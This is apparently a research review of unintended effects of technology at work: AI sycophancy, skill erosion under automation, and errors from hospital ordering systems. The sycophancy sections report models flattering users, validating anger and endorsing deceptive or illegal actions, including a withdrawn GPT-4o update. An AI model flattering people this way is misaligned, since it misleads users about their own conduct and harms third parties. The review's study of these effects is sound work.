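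They also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. A chatbot's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that led the model to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

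Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it and none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. This account comes from the company's early assessment of its own mistake, which does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Approval may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models from successive stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text were swayed by a claim placed in the question, and more so if it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, whereas all the later versions gave in more often.

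This tendency was already present after developers trained the models to imitate example answers, before they used any ratings. In one family of models, later training on preferences reduced it. The examples may have come from older chatbots that had learned to please users, but Yao and colleagues could not determine which factor was responsible. Their main experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so the effects of each stage may differ in the large models behind popular chatbots.

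### What flattery does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with someone else. The other person in the conflict never used the chatbot, so they are another of Clarke and Davison's usees.

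Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reported a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary AI model, and some talked to a model instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model offered 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

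This is probably because a slanted adviser can still supply useful facts, and people who expect flattery can discount it. Participants who rarely used AI moved less towards the other side, which fits this explanation. The extra-sycophantic model weakened the effect but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone.

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments on conflicts compared sycophantic AI with AI instructed to avoid sycophancy, so they don't show whether people would have done better with no AI at all. A quarrel may also be an unusually bad case, because the model gets only one side and has few facts to add. This is only a guess, since the reassuring effect was about as strong in decisions with a moral element as in others.

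Trial users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. People seem to like flattery only up to a point, so commercial pressure may not increase it indefinitely.

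### What earlier researchers foresaw

The account of compulsive use meets the first two conditions of the anticipation test because it dates from 2011 and 2012 and describes a path from reward to habit, and then to continued use despite harm. The evidence for the third condition is incomplete. Dependence among satisfied users is to be expected if enjoyment leads to both benefit and compulsion. But the trial by Fang and colleagues did not measure habits or failed attempts to stop, and a study would need to track both to show that chatbot users follow the same path.

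The eBay study and the research on sycophancy both concern people who misjudge their own interests, but the causes differ. In the eBay study, addiction develops first and then changes a person's opinion of the site, whereas a sycophantic model can change people's opinion of their own conduct in one conversation, before any habit has formed. The older research is still a good reason to distrust user satisfaction as a test of a product, and OpenAI might have avoided its mistake by giving satisfaction less weight.

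Shaping a product around what users respond to was familiar from games and social networks, and the GPT-4o update is a clear case of it in deployed AI. Flattery written for one individual is harder to find in the older work. In 1985 Solomonides and Levidow wrote of "compulsive technology" that submits entirely to its users' desires, a similar idea, but one about obedience rather than praise. In *Panel Report*, Turel, Matt and colleagues (2019) report that one panel speaker warned that "algorithmic intelligence" was shaping users' judgements and emotions, but did not explain how a system might do this by agreeing with them.

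The best precedent comes from the neighbouring field of human–computer interaction. *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, described an experiment in which a computer praised people for their work. The praise improved their opinion of the computer and of their own performance, even when they knew it had nothing to do with how well they had done. This showed, 25 years before ChatGPT, that people respond to flattery from a computer, but the experimenters had written the praise themselves rather than building a system that learned to flatter.

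None of this work describes flattery that no designer chose. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy at the time of the GPT-4o update. Sycophancy can also be a by-product of traits that developers do want. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites research in which models trained to be warm and empathic were more sycophantic. Researchers studying dark patterns would have looked for the person who decided to flatter users, but nobody had made that decision. The process this work leaves out is closer to what happens when an organisation rewards a proxy measure, in this case approval, instead of the outcome it wants.

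## Reliance on automation and the loss of skill

The loss of a skill is harder to notice than stress or compulsive use, because the work gets easier and the results often improve. *Skill erosion* means losing, or never developing, abilities that people still need after a system has taken over a task. Much of the early research on it concerned auditors and accountants, whose firms had tried out an earlier generation of AI in the 1980s.

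### The theory of technology dominance

That generation consisted of *expert systems*, programs that store specialists' knowledge and give advice on individual cases. Large professional firms expected them to cut labour costs and spread expertise, but almost entirely abandoned them within about ten years. In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the *theory of technology dominance* to explain this failure and predict how such systems would affect their users.

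*An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions. Four concern *reliance*, meaning that users take the system's reasoning and output into account when making their own decisions. Inexperienced people rely on a decision aid because they have little else to base a decision on. More experienced people rely on it when a task strains their abilities, when they are comfortable with the aid, and when its approach to a problem is similar to their own.

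One proposition is that an expert who uses an expert system can decide better than before, much as two colleagues decide better together. Another is that a novice with the same system runs a greater risk of a bad decision, because the novice has to collect and interpret the facts entered into the system and cannot tell whether its answer is reasonable.

The last two propositions are that continued use of the aid erodes the user's skill, and that a profession's knowledge stops growing if the whole profession uses such aids for long enough. The second is very hard to test, as Sutton and colleagues concede, because it is unclear how anyone would recognise that a field had stagnated.

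The theory predicts a loss of skill because decision aids take over the work that builds it. Experts learn from many cases which patterns of facts go with which solutions. Auditors learn these patterns through detailed and often tedious work. An expert who stops doing that work gradually forgets the patterns, and a novice who starts out with an aid may never learn them.

The evidence that automation keeps novices from developing skill is better than the evidence that it erodes the skill of experts. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues in which some management accountants learned with a computerised knowledge system and others with printed material. The group with the system did better while it had access to it. Several weeks later, when neither group had anything to consult, that group remembered less and did worse than the other. Another 2008 study, by Dowling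 and colleagues, compared auditors from different firms on a task they did by hand. Auditors whose firms used software that led them through every step were worse at identifying risks, although those firms may also have recruited or trained people differently. The main evidence that experts lose skill is a single case from an accounting firm in Finland.

### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias*, a concept from research on pilots and other operators, is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contradicting evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (a *commission error*) or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an *omission error*).

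Sutton and colleagues give examples of both. In one study, some doctors who used a diagnostic aid abandoned their own diagnosis when the aid did not suggest it, and in 5.2% of all cases the abandoned diagnosis was correct. In another, novices assessed internal controls, a company's safeguards against fraud and mistakes. Those whose software took them through a fixed list of controls were more likely to miss weaknesses that were not on the list than those who had to look for themselves.

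*Complacency* is assuming that all is well without knowing whether it is. Complacent people check too rarely. People become more complacent the longer a system works without a fault, and when other tasks compete for their attention.

Both concepts differ from skill erosion. A pilot can be complacent on a quiet flight and still be able to land the plane by hand. The Finnish case suggests how complacency can lead to a loss of skill over several years.

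### The Finnish accounting firm

The researchers found the case by accident. They were interviewing accountants about automation in general when three said they were struggling with a task that software used to do for them. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account, based on 25 interviews with 16 people. The researchers call the company AccComp. It has nearly 1,000 employees, and its services include accounting for other organisations.

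The task was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. In Finland a company can write off part of an asset's value in its own books without doing the same for tax. The differences add up over the years and are hard to trace if nobody reconciles them. Official guidance offers little practical help, so accountants learn mostly by doing.

In 2008 AccComp adopted a program that did nearly all of this. Accountants typed in what each asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the program did the calculations and produced tax forms ready to send. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants said it made no mistakes. Queries from the tax office had been routine but almost stopped, and the program supplied suitable text for answering the rest, which one accountant copied and pasted.

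After seven years (the 2018 article says more than ten), managers withdrew the program. They had no complaint about it but wanted one accounting system for the whole company, and the new system had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for the features they needed but could not name them all, because they did not know everything the old program did. The company dismissed one feature as a luxury, but it turned out to allocate the differences between book and tax depreciation. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why the figures did not match.

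AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier to trace and correct the errors. The one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date had resigned soon after the change. The rest worked out the method from old client files and forms left over from the program, studied the regulations, and took courses that were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

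### How reliance reinforced itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a diagram of causal loops. It starts from a burdensome task, which people can lighten in two ways. They can do it attentively until they become good at it, which is slow, or they can hand it to a program, which helps at once. If they choose the program, the following can happen:

1. The program lightens the work and makes no visible mistakes, so its users become complacent.
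2. Complacency weakens three habits: following what the program does with the data (*activity awareness*), keeping up with the rules (*competence maintenance*) and examining the results (*output assessment*).
3. Without these habits, skill declines.
4. With less skill, the task would be harder to do by hand, so people rely on the program even more.

Managers' decisions created a second feedback loop. The program improved the company's performance, so managers saw no reason to insist on training, and the lack of training further weakened the accountants' habits.

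The interviews contain examples of all three habits fading. The accountants rarely opened the function that explained the program's calculations. One stopped listening at training sessions because the new rules were already "thought out behind the software". They also sent reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for them. The explanation function may even have encouraged them to rely on the program. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think it reassured the accountants that they could look up the reasoning whenever they needed to.

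The diagram fits the interviews, but nobody has tested it as a model. Its basic shape comes from a template in management theory called "shifting the burden". Only four employees had experienced the loss themselves. They described it in retrospect, and no one had measured their skills before the program was introduced. Lack of practice might explain much of what happened, whether or not the employees became complacent. One accountant had never done this work by hand, so that person struggled because they had never developed the skill.

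### Why nobody noticed

Accountants normally discover a gap in their knowledge when they make a mistake or get stuck. At AccComp, the program prevented both. The tax office accepted the reports, the auditors did not complain, and the accountants had more time for other work, so nothing a manager would normally check showed a problem. Managers encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside training but never assessed whether they could do the task unaided. AccComp lost much of its remaining expertise when the person in charge of everybody's knowledge left, although giving one person that job had seemed a sensible precaution.

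The accountants were unlikely to notice that nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because they would first have had to know that this needed to be done. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, was surprised by how little they understood. When she asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

By contrast, *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, concludes that deskilling is the most visible way AI can harm a learner's development, because a decline shows up in assessments the learner used to pass. Both conclusions may be right, since a hospital that regularly examines its trainees without AI would see their results fall, and AccComp had no such examination.

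### Loan consultants who no longer decide

Automation can also take a task away from people who still know how to do it. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence*, studied a large German bank where, from 2017, an AI system decided on private loans of up to $100,000. Consultants entered the customer's details and passed on the decision, but they could not overrule it or see how the system had reached it. The researchers interviewed 53 of the bank's consultants and managers and 11 people at the system's supplier.

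The researchers studied *professional role identity*, a person's sense of who they are as a member of a profession and what they do. Consultants who had once made loan decisions themselves had enjoyed considerable standing, which one compared to a mayor's or a pastor's. Most now felt deskilled, and one described himself or herself as a data entry assistant. Former service-desk staff, who could not have become loan consultants before the system was introduced, felt it had given them a better job. The bank also benefited, because customers got a decision within minutes and fewer borrowers defaulted.

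The bank's consultants were "deskilled" in a different sense from the accountants, who could no longer do a task. The bank had stopped asking the consultants to do theirs. Strich and colleagues did not test whether the older consultants could still judge a loan application, but some of them did find a way around the system. It tended to reject applicants who had not lived in Germany for long, so these consultants changed one year of residence to two. The supplier could detect such changes and responded when a branch made many of them.

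The newcomers are a greater long-term concern, because little in their work would teach them how to judge a loan. One experienced consultant said they would be helpless if the system went offline. That sounds plausible, but the consultant's own status depended on being more skilled than the newcomers.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

The 1998 theory and the first article on AccComp meet the first two conditions of the anticipation test because they appeared before ChatGPT and explain how reliance leads to a loss of skill. The full causal loops came out in 2023, which is too late to count. To meet the third condition, researchers must show the same process in people who use deployed AI, which requires knowing how those people perform without it.

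The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after hospitals introduced it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused the whole drop, then in about six of every 100 patients, doctors missed an adenoma they would once have found.

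There is considerable doubt about whether the doctors lost skill, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often there is something to find. It did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The result is still a good reason to run a better study.

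In a small randomised trial, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers a task with a code library they did not know, and gave some of them an AI assistant. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those with the assistant understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly more efficient. Participants who used the assistant passively did worst, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use it that way, so the weaker or less interested participants may have chosen to.

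*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and those who asked for help did worse after the researchers removed it. Relying on the help may have weakened their skills, or people who found the puzzles difficult may have asked for it more often.

Randomised studies of AI's effect on learning have found both harm and benefit. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance*, ran experiments in mathematics and reading. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, people who had briefly used AI were less persistent and did worse immediately afterwards without it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations in test scores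 where instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Most of the scores came from supervised paper exams, where students could not have used AI. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the tools work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarises a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils with unrestricted AI did better in practice sessions than pupils who never had it, but worse afterwards, when neither group could use it. A version that guided pupils through the problem largely removed the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) points out that this kind of guidance has prevented losses but has not yet made people better at working unaided than those who had no AI.

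Restricting access does not always help, though. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a post on a research blog, describes an experiment in which students who could use an AI tutor from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to study alone. The students with unrestricted access consulted the tutor whenever they ran into difficulty and built up their understanding step by step.

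Other results are neutral or mildly positive:

- *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors among students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school.
- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils a week after they had practised mathematics. The most encouraging gains were only marginally significant. They appeared when pupils had AI help and also had to get three answers right in a row, and were mainly in material the pupils had practised.
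- *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found no significant difference in assignment scores between classes with and without AI. But students could resubmit their work until it passed, so the scores say little about what they could do alone.

*Brainrot* describes another trial, in which almost 1,000 management consultants worked on data science tasks outside their usual field. Those with AI did better, which shows that AI lets people do work they have not trained for. They may not have learned to do it themselves, though, because McCall's accountants also did better until the researchers took their system away.

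There is fairly direct evidence that AI can keep novices from learning, and equally direct evidence that it doesn't have to. There is little evidence that experienced people lose skill, apart from the disputed colonoscopy study. None of these results shows complacency developing before skill declines, as the causal loops would require. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports no claim about whole populations in either direction. The studies that can isolate an effect are small, and the large data sets do not record what people can do unaided.

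### Checking AI without the skill

The loss of skill matters most when somebody is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. A common safeguard is to have a person review an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, but making that person responsible for the result does not ensure that they can judge it. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for the reports, and in extreme cases Finnish accountants can go to prison for misreporting. They still stopped checking, and eventually lost the ability to check properly.

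Reviewers also get little practice at finding mistakes. If an AI model makes a serious error in one report out of 1,000 and a reviewer reads 20 reports a day, the reviewer will encounter an error about once every ten weeks. On other days, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything unread will produce the same results, so a manager who looks only at results cannot tell them apart. The problem gets worse as models improve, because errors become rarer. Sutton and colleagues quote the human-factors researcher Peter Hancock, who warned that users who rarely have to respond "will rarely respond when required".

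There is some direct evidence that relying on AI can erode skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarises a study in which people judged claims with the help of AI over several weeks. The AI immediately made them more accurate, but their accuracy before consulting it did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using it fell from week to week. They may have been trying less rather than losing ability, but either would cause reviewers to miss errors.

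Shen and Tamkin's result is relevant for the same reason. The skills that suffered included reading and debugging code, which programmers need to find errors in AI-written programs. If a software company gives its beginners' work to AI, or lets beginners do it passively with AI, it may have fewer people in ten years who can review the output. By then it may not be able to hire such people elsewhere, if its competitors have done the same.

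A reviewer does not always need the skill of the person who once did the work. A programmer can run tests on code without being able to write it, and an accountant can compare the output of two independent programs. But somebody still has to decide what to test for. At AccComp, a test for missing depreciation allocations would have been easy to run, but nobody there knew it was necessary.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

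Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people have always lost skills to technology, mostly without regret. Hardly anybody who drives an automatic car needs to be good at changing gears, and keeping up a useless skill takes time away from learning a useful one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that a person and an AI system together are often more capable than the person was before, and that research on earlier technologies gives reason to doubt that people generally become less able.

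AccComp can also support this view. The trouble began when managers withdrew a reliable program, and the accountants wanted it back. Their manager told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that profit margins in the business were so thin that "automation is the way to go". On this view, the mistake was to remove the software, and the lost skill only made the consequences worse. But the same manager also said, "I can never undervalue the importance of know-how". The company had come to depend on one supplier for expertise that its own clients were paying it to have. If the program had ever been wrong, the accountants would probably have signed the wrong figures.

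A skill is obsolete if people can lose it and nothing they are responsible for gets worse. An employer could test this by having some accountants regularly do part of the work by hand while others always use the AI system. It would then plant known errors in the system's output and count how many each group caught. People could safely lose the skill if both groups did equally well, but if those who had stopped practising caught fewer errors, the company would still need the skill for checking, even though nobody used it to do the original task.

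It also matters how often the system is unavailable and how quickly people can relearn the lost skills. AccComp had time to recover, with some damage to its reputation, but a pilot whose automatic controls fail may have only minutes.

In medicine, the decisive comparison is between patients' results before AI was introduced and their results when doctors use it. For colonoscopy, this comparison is still in dispute. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a randomised trial in which the same kind of AI did not improve detection. If that result is typical, even a small loss of unaided skill would leave patients worse off. But the loss might be worth accepting if the AI finds many more adenomas and hospitals can always provide it.

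## New errors when systems do not fit the work, as seen in hospitals

People who have kept all their skills still make mistakes when a system does not fit the way they work. The best measurements of such mistakes come from hospitals, which routinely record what a doctor ordered, what a nurse gave and whether the patient survived, while few offices keep comparable records. Much of the research belongs to *medical informatics*, a field related to information systems research that studies computing in health care and publishes mainly in medical journals. Even in this field, researchers know much more about the kinds of error than about how often each kind injures somebody.

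Much of the evidence concerns computerised physician order entry (CPOE) systems, which doctors use to prescribe drugs and request tests on a computer instead of on paper. Electronic orders are legible and reach the pharmacy faster, and software can compare them with the patient's other drugs. By 2005, studies had credited these systems with reducing medication errors by 17% to 81%. But Koppel, Metlay and colleagues pointed out in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005) that most of those studies had looked only for benefits.

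### Silent errors

In *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care*, Ash, Berg and Coiera (2004) described two groups of "silent errors" that they had seen clinical systems encourage. Errors in *entering and retrieving information* occur when a person uses the system, for example when a doctor picks the wrong drug because it is next to the right one in a list. Errors in *communication and coordination* occur between people who rely on the system to keep each other informed. For example, a doctor may enter an urgent order and assume that the nurse knows about it, while the nurse is at a bedside and has not looked at a screen for half an hour.

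Unlike Ash, Berg and Coiera, Koppel and colleagues estimated how common these errors were. They studied an American teaching hospital with 750 beds, where they began by interviewing junior doctors about stress and prescribing mistakes. Interviewees named the ordering system as a cause, so the researchers added questions about it to a survey, which 261 junior doctors completed. They also watched doctors, nurses and pharmacists at work. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely. Ten arose because the hospital's computer and paper records did not share information, and twelve because the software's rules did not match how people worked.

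One of the 22 was an unplanned gap in a patient's antibiotics:

1. To prevent unnecessary use, the hospital required a specialist to approve antibiotics, generally for three days at a time.
2. On the second day, a sticker on the patient's paper chart reminded the doctor to renew the approval.
3. Doctors now ordered drugs on the computer, which gave no such reminder, and often did not see the paper chart.
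4. The approval ran out, and the patient stopped receiving the drug.
5. A colleague who looked at the record later could not tell whether somebody had stopped the drug on purpose, so the gap sometimes continued indefinitely.

The sticker and the ordering system each worked as planned. The error happened because the doctor was not where the reminder was. In the survey, 83% of the junior doctors had seen such a gap in the previous three months, and 40% saw one at least a few times a week.

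Other errors also had ordinary causes. The screen listed drugs in the sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors took these for recommended doses. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy kept 10 mg tablets, a doctor might order 10 mg. Changing a dose did not cancel the old order, so a patient could get both doses. A doctor might need to open 20 screens to see every drug a patient was taking. If somebody asked late in the evening for a test "tomorrow" at seven, and the junior doctor entered the request after midnight, the patient waited an extra day.

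The article's summary overstates how often these risks occurred. It states that three quarters of the doctors had observed each of its main examples, and that this indicates they occur at least weekly. The survey covered only ten of the 22 risks, and the share of doctors who had encountered them ranged from about half to nine in ten. For every risk in the published table, the most common answer among doctors who had encountered it was "less than once a week". The survey measured risks rather than injuries. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, and the study did not compare the hospital with one that still used paper.

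Supporters of the technology objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital had since replaced it (American Medical News, 2005). The objection is fair for the findings about small type and monochrome screens, but weaker for the antibiotic gap, which could occur in any hospital that keeps a reminder separate from where doctors make the decision.

Newer systems have not eliminated such errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use* describes a review of 2,522 reports of ordering errors from six sites, of which 51.9% were related to the ordering system. The study, *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, lists orders that never reached the right place, wrong doses and duplicate orders as the most frequent problems. The reviewers could assign a cause in only 31% of these cases because the reports varied so much in quality.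 Staff also cannot report errors that nobody noticed, so these are probably under-represented.

### Deaths after an ordering system was installed

In October 2002, a children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced a commercial ordering system throughout the building within six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether it had reduced deaths among children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 such children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died, about 21 fewer than did. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

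According to LinuxMedNews' *Increased Mortality After CPOE Implementation* (2005), the system did reduce harm from medicines, as the hospital had hoped. If so, a hospital that counted only medication errors would have called the installation a success.

Delay is the likeliest explanation for the deaths. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, list four changes that the hospital made along with electronic ordering:

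- Staff could no longer send orders for a child who was still on the way. They had to wait until the child had arrived and was registered.
- Medicines came from a central pharmacy instead of a nearby one.
- Doctors and nurses were further apart while the doctors wrote orders.
- People throughout the hospital took on different roles.

The hospital also started without *order sets* for intensive care, which are ready-made groups of orders for common situations. They save doctors from entering each order separately while a child is critically ill.

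But Han and colleagues did not measure the delays, as Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner (2006) noted in *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls*, so the delays are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the rise in deaths. Gesteland and colleagues argue that the hospital should have anticipated slower delivery of medicines, even if it could not have anticipated the deaths. Winter illness is a less likely explanation because, according to MDedge, the rise persisted when Han's team compared the same five months of each year.

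A second hospital installed the same ordering system and did not see deaths rise as they had in Pittsburgh. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths among 2,533 children in intensive care during the 13 months before the change and the 13 months after it. Deaths fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 284 of the children had come from other hospitals, too few to establish a modest rise or fall in that group's deaths. A rise like Pittsburgh's would still have been obvious, because it would have raised the group's death rate from 9.6% to about 22%, whereas the actual rate after the change was 6.29%.

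In 2010 Christopher Longhurst's team linked electronic ordering to a 20% fall in deaths at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California. It was the first time anyone had linked electronic ordering to a significant hospital-wide fall in deaths, according to Stanford Medicine (2010).

| Patients | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, transferred children | 2.80% (13 months) | 6.57% (5 months) |
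| Second hospital, all children in intensive care | 4.22% (13 months) | 3.46% (13 months) |
| Second hospital, transferred children only | 9.6% (13 months) | 6.29% (13 months) |
| Packard, nearly all inpatients | 1.01% (almost 7 years) | 0.72% (18 months) |

The Packard rates in the table are unadjusted, which is why they show a fall of more than 20%.

### How the installation could explain the difference

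Before the second hospital switched, its leaders and Pittsburgh's reviewed what had gone wrong at Pittsburgh, according to a US government summary of the study by Del Beccaro and colleagues. The second hospital prepared standard order sets and found other ways to make ordering quicker. It kept a way to get medicines without the system in an emergency, and it told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Packard's team also learned from earlier installations, at children's hospitals using the same supplier's software. It adds that Pittsburgh later found the causes of its problems and reversed the rise.

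This is good evidence that the software alone did not determine the result. The second hospital changed the things that people blamed in Pittsburgh, and its death rate did not rise. But it changed them all at once, so nobody can tell which changes mattered, or whether the death rate would have risen without them.

Studies that compare one hospital before and after a change cannot separate the effect of the software from that of everything else that changed at the same time. Packard also altered its staffing and workflow, according to California Healthline's *CPOE Leads to Drop in Patient Mortality, California Study Finds*. Longhurst's team compared 18 months with almost seven earlier years, during which medical care may have been improving for other reasons. The confidence interval for the fall in mortality ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the data are compatible with almost no effect. A stronger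 design would introduce the system in different hospitals at randomly chosen dates and compare them with hospitals still waiting for it.

Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts to explain the conflict between the Pittsburgh study and the one by Del Beccaro's team. They concluded that the two were "almost non-comparable", because the hospitals had installed the system so differently and the studies had different designs. They also thought that results often depend more on the organisation than on the particular technology. It is therefore not very useful to ask whether electronic ordering is safe without specifying the hospital and how it plans to introduce the system.

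### Workarounds

When a system does not fit the work, people often resort to a *workaround*, a deliberate departure from the prescribed way of using the system. The loan consultants did this when they changed a customer's years of residence. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) describes workarounds as a process in which several factors determine whether people consider a workaround and how they carry it out. The theory covers disobedience and also how a workaround can lead managers to change the system officially.

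At the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, workarounds were both useful and risky. Nurses were supposed to record each dose when they gave it, which meant stopping to find a free computer, log on, open the patient's record and enter the time for each drug. They told the researchers that they recorded up to 60% of doses later, often at the end of the shift. This let them get medicines to patients on time but made the record unreliable. Doctors who needed the true time of a dose went looking for the nurse, and the interruption could cause new mistakes. Staff recorded some drugs, especially insulin, on separate sheets of paper, and that information sometimes got lost.

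*How do Unintended Consequences Emerge from EHR Implementation?* (Trocin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines an electronic health record in north-eastern Italy using the concept of an *affordance*, something a technology makes it possible for a particular person to do in a particular setting. An electronic record lets a nurse log a dose at once, but whether the nurse does so depends on the software, the nurse's attitudes and skills, and the organisation of the ward. If nurses log doses late, doctors cannot use the record to time the next one.

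Trocin and colleagues identified four kinds of action that lead to unintended consequences: flexing, bypassing, avoiding and reorganising. According to Benbya and colleagues, the first three had undesirable results in the Italian case, and only reorganising had desirable ones. This may be because a nurse who keeps insulin doses on paper solves the problem for one person, while a ward that reorganises its work can solve it for everybody who needs the information. But bypassing a system is not always harmful. The second children's hospital planned its emergency route around the ordering system in advance, and everybody knew about it.

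Trocin and colleagues call a consequence unintended if the system's designers and implementers did not anticipate or plan it. They chose this viewpoint because those people's intentions are the best documented. The choice is practical, but it has the bias that Clarke and Davison criticise. If managers expected nurses to spend an extra hour typing, that hour would not count as unintended, even if the nurses did not want it.

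### Warnings that people stop reading

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to overlook or dismiss warnings after seeing too many of them. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department*, a review of research on medicines in emergency care, lists it among the known problems of ordering systems. Koppel and colleagues saw how it can begin at their hospital, where the system warned about allergies only after a doctor had ordered the drug. Some doctors ignored the warnings, mainly because they came so late, but also because the doctors had many drugs to order and the allergy information might be false. They came to rely on pharmacists to catch allergies instead, although nobody had formally given the pharmacists that responsibility.

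Hospitals often measure the problem by the *override rate*, the share of warnings that users dismiss. A high rate does not prove that doctors are careless. Suppose a system gives 100 warnings, of which five matter. A doctor who judges every warning correctly will override 95% of them, and so will a doctor who heeds five at random, but the second doctor will probably miss at least four of the five that matter. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to know which warnings each doctor overrode and what happened to the patients.

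The usual response to errors, adding alerts, can make alert fatigue worse. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of an Australian health district, found that staff frequently named new alerts as a way to redesign the system after a mistake. Even if each new alert is sensible by itself, it competes with the others for attention.

Bostrom and Heinen criticised a similar habit in 1977. They complained that system designers went straight from listing symptoms to "instant solutions" without establishing the cause (cited in Rieskamp, Budnik and Mirbabaie, 2025, *Why AI Deployment Fails in Organisations*). For the antibiotic gap, an instant solution would be another pop-up message. It might be better to ask for the length of treatment when the doctor first orders the drug, so that nobody has to remember the third day.

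Legal risk may also discourage hospitals from removing alerts. Benbya and colleagues cite Yeongin and colleagues (2022), who found that IT gives physicians more information about risks but also exposes them to legal claims, which encourages defensive medicine. A manager could worry about removing a warning for the same reason, since the decision would look bad if a patient later came to harm.

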